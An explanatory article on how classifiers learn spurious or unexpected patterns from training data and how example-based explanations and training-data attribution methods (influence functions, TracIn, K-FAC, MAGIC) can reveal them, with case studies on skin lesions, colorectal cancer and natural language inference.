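# Using training examples to detect complex or unexpected patterns learned by a classifier

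## What a classifier can pick up from its training data, and how examples can reveal it

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. It might mark an email as spam or legitimate, or a photographed skin lesion as benign or malignant. Modern classifiers learn their rules from examples. Developers collect inputs whose correct labels they already know, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match those labels. The program can learn many kinds of patterns this way, where a pattern is any regularity linking inputs to labels that a classifier could use to make predictions. Developers expect many of these patterns. Others are accidents of how the data was collected, and occasionally one reflects a real fact about the subject that nobody had thought of.

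Example-based explanations help people find out which patterns a classifier uses. They consist of data, such as the training examples that most influenced a prediction or a set of examples that the classifier treats as similar. A person then looks for what those examples have in common.

### Why a good test score can mislead

The training set is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its label. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The training algorithm adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the loss. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should get from x to y. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited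 control over which one the algorithm finds. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a model that relies on the background does well on the training photographs but misclassifies a cow on sand as a camel.

A classifier that identifies animals by the background could in principle have used their shape. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) lists several reasons why models often rely on the background instead. The background may be easier to fit or less noisy in the training data. A very large model can also memorise the few training photographs where the background is misleading, so it can fit the data without learning a better rule.

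Developers usually test a model on labelled data they kept out of training. But if the test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones, the cows in them stand on grass too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, say that held-out data commonly share the misleading pattern, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the model where the pattern no longer holds.

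Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a classifier on photographs from a public skin-lesion collection in which coloured patches often appear alongside benign lesions. They made the link perfect, with a patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. The model was 99% accurate on held-out images with the same arrangement, but only 51% accurate on images without patches. It called almost all the patch-free images malignant, so it got 99% of the malignant lesions right but only 4% of the benign ones. When the researchers put the patches on the malignant images instead, accuracy was 2%. A model of the same design trained on data without the bias reached 81% on patch-free images, so the lesions themselves contained plenty of information the first model could have used.

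### Three questions about a pattern

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact in a way that describes the problem with the coloured patch. Let f be a function that checks an input for some feature, so that f(x) = 1 if x has the feature and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution that the training data come from, and D* the ideal distribution, which represents the task people actually want the model to learn. Then f is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label y in D but not in D*. With skin lesions, f(x) = 1 when the image contains a patch. Every training image with a patch has the same label, but among lesions in general a patch should be unrelated to the diagnosis.

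A spurious pattern, often called an "artifact" or "shortcut", predicts the label in the training data but not in the task the classifier is meant to perform. We usually can't sample directly from D*, the data distribution for that intended task, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained experts labeling inputs drawn from wherever the model will operate.

The definition is about data, and it leaves open whether a given model makes any use of f. It also assumes that somebody knows what D* looks like. So it helps to keep three questions apart:

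1. Is the pattern in the training data?
2. Does the model rely on it?
3. Is it illegitimate for the task?

At least for simple features, one can check whether the data contains a pattern by counting how often each label occurs among inputs with the feature and among those without it. Checking whether a model relies on the pattern takes an experiment. The model relies on it if its predictions change when someone adds, removes or alters the pattern while everything relevant to the label stays the same, which is roughly what moving the coloured patches did. A model may ignore a strong pattern in its data, or rely on it for only some predictions.

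Whether a pattern is legitimate is harder to establish, because data and experiments alone can't settle it. Steinmann and colleagues' running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often, both in nature and in the dataset, so if D* means birds as they are found in nature, the background is not an artifact. Steinmann and colleagues still count it as spurious because the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but they add that it would not be spurious for someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat. How well the formula works depends on the choice of D*, which is a judgement about the task.

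Researchers call patterns spurious for different reasons. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers that discuss spurious correlations and found that 44% used the term for patterns that fail to hold on new data, 36% for patterns irrelevant to the task, 28% for harmful ones and 18% for ones a human would not use (a paper could count more than once). Only 4% used it as statisticians do, to describe correlations that are not causal. Whether a human would use a pattern seems the weakest of these criteria, since it would rule out a pattern merely for being unexpected. An unexpected pattern is one people would not have thought of as a reason for the label, and it may or may not be spurious.

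Whether a learned pattern is a problem can depend on how the classifier is used. One well-known model of pneumonia deaths let people plot the contribution of each item in a patient's record, which showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying. Any physician would expect the opposite, yet the model was highly accurate on its test set, according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). The pattern was real because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and more of them survived. Asthma is therefore a sound guide for predicting who will die under usual care, but using it to decide whom to admit is dangerous, because the low risk comes from the treatment that the decision might withhold.

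It took medical knowledge to see this, and people still disagree about the remedy. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers working with a physician edited the model to remove the effect of asthma. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to an earlier repair of the same kind, on the grounds that the model estimated a different quantity from the one its users wanted, and adjusting the odd-looking terms does not correct that. The objection seems right, because other items in the record could reflect the same effect of treatment without looking as strange as asthma did.

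Other unexpected patterns turn out to be sound. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict deaths from colorectal cancer from microscope slides. The model produces a risk score rather than a class, but the problem of finding its patterns is the same. Standard clinical facts such as tumour stage and grade explained only 18% of the variation in its scores. The researchers then used a separate image-similarity model to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups, and measured how much of each case fell into each group. These measurements together explained 73% to 80% of the variation. Pathologists looked at sample patches from the ten most informative groups, and the group with by far the highest risk scores showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat.

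This feature predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category, so it was not just a stand-in for how deeply the tumour had grown, which doctors already use. Pathologists elsewhere had meanwhile described a very similar feature by eye, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no other tissue in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two and found direct contact in about 67% of 175 patches from the model-derived group and in none of 125 patches from outside it. In tumours without direct contact, the looser feature did not significantly predict worse survival, so the model-derived group captured the relevant pattern but was too broad.

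Later evidence has supported the narrower pattern. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven groups of patients, 5,932 people in all. Those whose tumours touched fat died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others after adjustment for other risk factors (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective, so a prospective trial is still missing. Even so, deleting the pattern because it looked odd would have made the model worse.

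### Granular and abstract patterns

Patterns also differ in how hard they are to locate. A granular pattern sits in one identifiable piece of the input, such as a word or a region of an image. The coloured patch beside a skin lesion is one example.

An abstract pattern is a relation between parts of the input. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In common training sets, a second sentence that follows from the first tends to reuse its words, so a model can do well by measuring word overlap. Such a model would wrongly accept that "the clerk thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the clerk", because both sentences contain the same words. The pattern does not depend on any single word, so, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues note, methods that count which words occur with which labels will not find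 it.

### What a map of the test input leaves out

Feature attribution, the most familiar way to explain a single prediction, scores each word or pixel of an input by how much it mattered. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score for a label would change if a pixel changed slightly. A saliency map shows the attribution scores as a heat map over the input. This can work very well for a granular pattern that is clearly visible. On the skin-lesion images, the biased model's saliency maps highlighted the patch.

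Word overlap is harder to spot from a map alone. In the sentence pair above, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so a perfectly accurate map would highlight them all. The reader would see that the words mattered but couldn't tell that they mattered because they matched. Training examples can help because many contain both matching and non-matching words. If the map highlights only the matching words in an influential training pair, the reader can see the pattern by comparing them with the other words.

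The difficulty with relations seems to be general. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) analysed saliency methods on datasets built from logical relations, and report that every one missed information needed for classification in some scenarios.

A classifier can also learn to rely on the absence of a feature, which a map of the test input cannot highlight. Hesse and colleagues found this when they tried to repair their skin-lesion model. During training, they penalised the model for giving weight to the patch when it scored an image as benign. Accuracy on patch-free images rose from 51% to 77%, but the model recognised only 17% of malignant images with patches. It was still using the lack of a patch as evidence of cancer. No ordinary map of a malignant training image could have exposed this, because those images contained no patch. The researchers found it by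 computing maps for the "malignant" label on *benign* images, where the patch was present and counted against that label.

Even a visible, granular pattern may not show up in every saliency map. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses cases where a model uses a shortcut consistently but the explanations of individual images reveal it only some of the time. It proposes summarising the maps of many images.

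### The main kinds of example-based explanation

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that explain a model with real examples from its data. The types of method differ in how they choose the examples, and so in what they could reveal. Suppose the biased skin-lesion model classifies a malignant lesion as benign because the photograph (the test input) contains a coloured patch.

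*Similar examples* are the training examples closest to the test input. Distance between raw pixels mostly reflects the data rather than the model, so many methods compare the model's internal representations of the images, which are the lists of numbers it computes just before its final decision. If the nearest neighbours were benign lesions of every shape and colour, all with patches, people would have an obvious reason to suspect that the model was relying on the patch.

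*Influential examples* are the training examples whose removal would have changed the prediction most. Methods estimate this with an influence score, which measures how much one training example supported or opposed the prediction. Here, influential examples could include the patched benign images from which the model learned its rule. Poché and colleagues judge influential examples more relevant to the model than similar examples, but harder for people to interpret.

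*Prototypes* are examples or points chosen to represent a class, or a group of examples the model treats alike. If every prototype picture for "benign" had a patch, someone could notice the pattern without first finding a wrong prediction. However, many methods pick prototypes from the data alone, so their prototypes can show that a pattern is in the training set but not that the model uses it.

The *counterfactual example* for a test input x′ is the closest example x that the model classifies differently. Ideally, this would be a nearly identical lesion with no patch, which the model classifies as malignant. Real datasets seldom contain such a close match, and artificial images made to provide one can look implausible. A counterfactual edit, by contrast, is a small change that removes a suspected pattern from an input without changing its correct label, so that people can test whether the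 model relies on that pattern.

With all four kinds of example, the viewer still has to infer which feature the model used. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the model used the colour when it used the shape. The patched lesions could mislead in the same way, because they might also share a camera, a clinic's lighting or a skin tone. Looking at more of them may not show which shared feature the model used.

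## How training examples are ranked by their effect on a prediction

The most direct way to measure how much a training example mattered to a prediction is to delete it, train the model again and see what changes. To write this as a formula, let z be a training example with its label, and z′ the test input with a label. Let L(z′, θ) be the loss on z′ when the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, have the values θ. Training on all the data gives θ̂, and training without z gives θ̂₋z. The effect of z is then

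L(z′, θ̂₋z) − L(z′, θ̂).

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) treats this difference as the natural ground truth. If it is positive, the loss on z′ would have been higher without z, so z supported the label in z′; if it is negative, z opposed that label. All the scores below follow this sign convention.

When the model is wrong, the training examples that contributed to the mistake get negative scores if z′ has the true label and positive scores if z′ has the label the model predicted.

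Leave-one-out retraining takes one training run per training example. For a model that trains in ten minutes on 50,000 images, this would take almost a year. The results are also noisy, because training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore give slightly different models, and the effect of removing one image can easily be too small to distinguish from that difference.

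### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a shortcut from statistics. It calculates how the trained parameters would change if a training example's weight were changed very slightly, rather than if the example were deleted.

1. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n examples. At the minimum, the gradient of R is zero.
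2. Give z a little extra weight ε. The new minimum, θ̂ε, is where the gradient of R(θ) + εL(z, θ) is zero.
3. For small ε the two minima lie close together, so the gradient of R at θ̂ε is approximately H(θ̂ε − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement gives θ̂ε − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z.
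4. Multiplying that movement by g′, the gradient of the loss on the test input, gives the change in the test loss, −ε g′ᵀH⁻¹g.

Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in test loss after deletion is therefore 1/n times the influence score

I(z, z′) = g′ᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign in front because it describes the effect of increasing z's weight, so supporting examples get negative scores.

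The training gradient g is large when the model fits z badly, so poorly fitted examples tend to have large scores. The test gradient g′ shows which parameter changes would affect this prediction. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the loss on other examples, z cannot have moved them far in that direction.

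Koh and Liang tested the score on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They removed 20 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned had a strongly positive score for the true label, and the other three had strongly negative scores. The model's coefficients were much less revealing, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child.

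### A worked example

In a simple example, a model ignores its input and always predicts one constant, θ. The loss for a label y is ½(y − θ)², and the training labels are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average training loss is lowest at the mean label, so θ = 1. The test label is 2.

The gradient of the loss is θ − y, which is 1 for each training 0, −3 for the 4, and −1 for the test input. The loss has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The score is (−1)(1) = −1 for each 0 and (−1)(−3) = +3 for the 4. The 4 has a positive score because the prediction is too low and only the 4 pulls it up. Dividing a score by n = 4 gives the predicted change in test loss after removing that example.

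| Training label | Influence score | Predicted change on removal | Actual change after retraining | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.28 | −1 |
| The 4 | +3 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but the estimate for the 4 is only half the true value. Removing the 4 moves θ from 1 to 0, but the formula gives 0.25 because it uses the curvature of all four examples instead of the three that remain. The formula also uses the slope of the test loss at θ = 1, although the loss gets steeper as θ falls. Both errors are smaller in a large dataset, where removing one example hardly changes the parameters.

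### Damping, and what the score then estimates

The constant model's loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point, and training has converged to that point. The derivation depends on these two conditions. When they hold, the influence score is the exact rate at which the test loss changes with a small change in a training example's weight, but using it to predict the effect of removing the example entirely is still an approximation.

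Neural networks usually meet neither condition. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that they have many minima and that training typically stops at parameters that are not a minimum. The loss may then be flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, or it may curve downwards in some directions, so the inverse reverses the sign of their contributions.

The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, adding a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature in one direction is 0.001, inverting H without damping multiplies that part of the gradient by 1,000. With λ = 0.01, the factor is about 91. For a curvature of −0.002, the factor changes from −500 to +125. The choice of λ can therefore change the ranking. If λ is very large, the curvature hardly matters and examples are ranked by the plain dot product of gradients, g′·g.

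Researchers often also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that omits the second derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. For the usual classification losses, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

Koh and Liang tested damping on a small image network that had not converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. Retraining also started from the trained parameters, which keeps the new model close to the old one, where a local approximation is more accurate.

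Later work found that a damped score is better understood as an approximation of the proximal Bregman response function than of the effect of retraining without z. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) defines this function, which describes what would happen if someone changed how well the trained model fits z, with a penalty for changing its parameters or outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it as the quantity that influence functions approximate in models that are non-convex or have not converged. This seems an acceptable substitute for finding patterns, since the aim is to understand the existing model rather than one trained without z.

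### Cheaper scores

The Hessian, H, has one row and one column for each parameter. For BERT, a language model often used to build text classifiers, storing H would take about 12 petabytes. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by solving for H⁻¹g′ directly, which requires only products of H with a vector. Each test input needs this calculation once, then one multiplication per training example. The method is still slow enough that people look for substitutes.

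**Nearest neighbours.** The substitute that needs the least computation ranks training examples by how close their internal representations are to that of the test input, using Euclidean distance, the dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. It does not use labels or losses. The ranking can favour similar examples that did not affect the prediction and miss dissimilar ones that had a large effect. When Koh and Liang studied a network that tells dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs.

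**Gradient similarity.** Leaving out the Hessian gives the dot product g′·g, which is positive if a small training step on z would also reduce the loss on z′. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives the gradient cosine, which runs from −1 to +1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses the gradient cosine because it needs no Hessian and because, in earlier tests, it best satisfied basic requirements for explanations by similar examples. One requirement was that the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the test input.

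The cosine ignores the size of the gradients. In the constant example, it gives −1 for each 0 and +1 for the 4, so the 4 no longer stands out as three times as influential. With many parameters, the cosine can take any value between −1 and +1, and it ranks examples by how closely the direction of their gradient matches that of the test input's gradient. Ignoring size can help, because otherwise a few outliers with huge gradients may top the list for every test input.

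Gradient cosine is closely related to nearest neighbours when the gradients come only from the last layer of a two-class model. An example's gradient is then its representation multiplied by the probability the model gave to the wrong label, with a sign that depends on the example's own label. Gradient cosine divides each gradient by its length, which removes the probability and leaves the cosine similarity of the two representations, with the sign flipped if the examples' labels differ. A close neighbour with the opposite label therefore ranks near the top by similarity but near the bottom by gradient cosine.

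**TracIn** follows the test loss during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal version in which each training step uses a single example. The influence of a training example z is the total fall in test loss over all the steps that used z. The influences of all the training examples then add up exactly to the fall in test loss over the whole of training.

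Measuring this would require knowing the test input before training. However, one step of plain gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is the step size, so the test loss falls by approximately η g′·g. The practical version adds up this product over a few saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g′ᵢ · gᵢ,

where g′ᵢ and gᵢ are the gradients at checkpoint i. On a small network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual changes in test loss at individual steps. The choice of checkpoints matters too: a single one from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one, since by the end the gradients are small.

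TracIn and an influence function can give different results even when both are accurate. Suppose the constant model starts at θ = 3 and moves to θ = 1, with a checkpoint at each value and the same step size η. At θ = 3 the prediction is too high for the test label 2, so each 0 moves it in the right direction and has a product of (1)(3) = +3, while the 4 has (1)(−1) = −1. At θ = 1 the products are −1 for each 0 and +3 for the 4, as before. Summing over the checkpoints and multiplying by η gives every training example a score of +2η. TracIn includes the zeros' helpful effect early in training, which the influence function leaves out because it is computed only at the end.

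### Whether cheap scores can replace expensive ones

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) compares these scores on BERT models for two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It uses 100 test inputs and 500 training examples from each dataset to check how similarly the methods rank the training examples.

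Leaving out the Hessian or using only the last layer instead of the top five barely changed the rankings. Rankings by similarity correlated only modestly with rankings by gradient, probably in part because of the sign that separates matching from opposing labels.

The similarity scores still did well on other tests. Removing the examples they ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's confidence about as much as removing those ranked highest by gradient methods. The researchers also compared each ranking with the one from an untrained model, reasoning that a good score should depend on what the model has learned. For film reviews, the correlations were between 0.005 and 0.056 for similarity scores and about −0.02 for gradient scores that ignore size. The correlations for influence functions and the plain gradient product were about −0.29, which is harder to dismiss as negligible.

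On a 2015 graphics card, an influence function over the top five layers took about five minutes per test input. An influence function over the last layer alone took less than 0.01 seconds, and similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds. For all 1,821 film-review test inputs, that is about six days for the five-layer influence function and 0.2 seconds for similarity.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, which applied 12 methods to seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The correlation between gradient scores and similarity measured by separate text-embedding models was negligible. Correlations were generally much lower than in the 2021 study, so there is less reason to treat the methods as interchangeable.

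Schoenegger and Roth also tested how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two training documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used text embeddings and the other used word matching. They conclude that a score that takes little compute can reasonably replace one that takes a lot only if both come from the same family. They caution that simple classifiers may behave differently from the text-generating models they studied.

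### Newer results on accuracy and cost

Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a test with known answers. They trained small language models on a large body of text, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction. They kept the test sentences that only the model trained on the full text handled correctly, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction.

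Gradient cosine was consistently the weakest method. K-FAC did best on grammar. It approximates the Hessian one layer at a time as a product of two much smaller matrices that take little compute to invert. Success varied widely by grammatical construction, with up to 86% of the top ten examples correct for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". An ordinary word search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns.

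Most of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the construction indirectly, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". The model may have used these sentences as evidence, but they make the common feature harder to see. The rankings also relied on comparing a correct test sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one. A person who doesn't yet know the pattern can't construct such a pair, and for reflexive pronouns the correct sentence alone was not enough.

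When Sindlinger and colleagues tested factual knowledge with gradient size discarded, about 22% of the top-ranked examples were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this problem to discarding gradient size, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

The K-FAC results suggest that the Hessian is useful, whereas the 2021 comparison had suggested it might be unnecessary. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) also found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores on small classifiers of handwritten digits. Most of the loss in score quality came from K-FAC's errors in the amount of curvature along each direction, which an extended version called EK-FAC corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from that correction in their language models,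 so its extra pass through the data may not always be worthwhile.

Methods that follow the training run usually assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier steps and scales each parameter's update separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch using a more elaborate method related to TracIn. They left an example out of one training step, let training continue and compared the actual change in loss with the estimated change. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.48 to 0.84 for one GPT-2 language model and from 0.12 to 0.51 for an image network.

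When the steps were ten times bigger, even the corrected scores had a correlation of only 0.09 for the same image network. Each step adds a small error because the method treats a curved path as straight, and these errors accumulate until the end of training. Estimates are therefore more reliable for examples that the model saw late in training.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) brought the largest gain in accuracy. It computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight by working backwards through the whole training run. The method holds the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so that models differ only because of the data. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses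 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions were less accurate when they removed larger shares, because a derivative describes only small changes.

Explaining one test input this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. That is less than EK-FAC needs for a single input, but the compute grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so explaining a thousand would take as much as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to estimate the effects on many test inputs with limited compute.

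MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data's weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of such scores depends on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, though this ignores whatever the model learned in those steps.

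### Effects of groups

A classifier usually learns a pattern from many examples together, and scores for single examples may not add up to the effect of the group. In the constant model, for example, each training 0 has a predicted effect of −0.25 on the test loss if removed, so removing all three should lower the loss by 0.75. Removing them would actually leave only the 4, which would move θ to 4 and raise the loss by 1.5.

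Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Pruthi and colleagues point out that deleting one of several copies is likely to change nothing, even if the copies are influential together. For this reason, Tailor and colleagues score whole sets of examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them. This avoids counting the same information twice.

The skin-lesion classifier described earlier learned to associate coloured patches with benign lesions. If a thousand training images had a patch, deleting one would leave 999 from which to learn the same rule, so the true leave-one-out effect of each would be close to zero. Even perfect estimates of these effects could fail to show how much the patches mattered. For detecting patterns, accurate estimates matter less than having examples that share the pattern at the top of the ranking, which a fairly inaccurate score may also achieve.

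A readable pattern among the top examples is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) notes that a text's source, its structure and its overlap in wording can each produce the same score.

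## Word overlap in sentence pairs: testing for a suspected pattern

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) ran an early test of influence functions on text classifiers in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They studied a model that compares two sentences. They wanted to know whether influence scores work on a large neural network, and whether the most influential training examples would show that the model relied on word overlap, as people already suspected.

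### The task and the suspected pattern

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 labelled pairs. Its premises come from fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. For each premise, a hired writer wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

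An easy way to write a definitely correct sentence is to repeat part of the premise, and this seems to have affected the data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and found 2,158 with the label "entailment" and only 261 with another label. About 89% of these pairs are entailments, compared with about a third of the whole collection. Even the exceptions may not teach a model much about word order, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could learn a separate rule for those.

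McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS, in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise but only half of the pairs are entailments. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The templates cover three rules a model might follow:

- **Lexical overlap:** accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words. This fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
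- **Subsequence:** accept any unbroken run of words from the premise. This fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- **Constituent:** accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

A model that followed the overlap rule would answer "entailment" every time. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI came close, getting nearly all the true entailments right but in most cases fewer than 10% of the non-entailments. BERT, the strongest of the four, was about 84% accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs and 0% accurate when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. The difficulty of these sentences alone doesn't explain the results, since online workers scored 75% on the entailments and 77% on the non-entailments. BERT could also learn to handle them, and did very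 well on HANS after the researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data.

### Removing the most influential examples

Han and colleagues trained a BERT model on 10,000 randomly chosen MNLI pairs, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment". To reduce computation, they adjusted only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the final decision layer. The model was 84.6% accurate on held-out MNLI pairs. If the sample resembled the full training set, it contained about 55 entailment pairs with complete word overlap and only about seven non-entailment pairs with complete overlap.

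They trained a second BERT model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, a task in which a single word often determines the answer. They explained the model predictions for 50 film-review sentences and 30 HANS pairs, one from each of the 30 templates. They computed influence scores for the label the model had predicted, so a positive score means that a training example supported the prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. Scoring all 10,000 training examples took about ten minutes per test input.

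BERT does not meet the conditions under which influence functions are exact, so the researchers checked the scores by retraining. For each test input, they removed 10% of the training examples, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence in the original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random starting points.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, inference | Change in confidence, sentiment |
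|---|---|---|
| Most supporting 10% | −11.62% | −6.00% |
| Most opposing 10% | +2.01% | +0.17% |
| 10% with scores nearest zero | +1.01% | −1.30% |
| Random 10% | +0.13% | −1.67% |

Removing the supporting examples clearly had more effect than removing random ones. The evidence for the opposing examples is weaker, because removing them in the inference task raised confidence by 2.01% ± 1.44%, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of removing random examples.

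The random group may also be too easy a comparison. If the examples that support an "entailment" prediction are mostly entailments, removing 1,000 of them leaves a training set with far fewer entailments. That alone could make a model less confident when predicting entailment, even if the scores had picked those examples badly. Removing random examples with the same mix of labels would have tested this.

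A list of 1,000 examples is also far more than anyone would read. In their 2021 comparison of attribution methods, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed shorter lists from a similar model's 10,000 training pairs. Removing the 500 pairs with the highest influence scores lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.407 on average, compared with 0.029 for 500 random pairs. But removing the top 50 lowered it by only 0.042, compared with 0.039 for random pairs. Choosing the 50 by similarity worked better, lowering it by 0.088 to 0.106. The influence scores in this test used only BERT's last layer, so Han and colleagues' scores might have done better. Still, a good result for the top 1,000 doesn't guarantee that the first ten matter much.

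More recent removal tests use stricter comparisons. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. This lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more (median about 12) than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. It also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences worded like the test sentences, so the influence scores captured something that a word search would miss. These models predict text rather than class labels, so the result doesn't depend on an imbalance between labels.

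### Why saliency and influence agreed only for sentiment

Han and colleagues also compared influence with saliency maps of the test inputs. They scored each word by multiplying its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, by the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. They set the sign so that a positive score meant the word supported the prediction. Saliency scores apply to words and influence scores to training examples, so the researchers couldn't compare them directly and instead looked for consequences that should follow if both methods described the same behaviour.

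For each prediction, they took the word that most supported it and looked at training examples with that word and the predicted label. In sentiment analysis, these examples tended to have higher influence scores than examples containing the test input's other words. In natural language inference, they tended to have lower scores.

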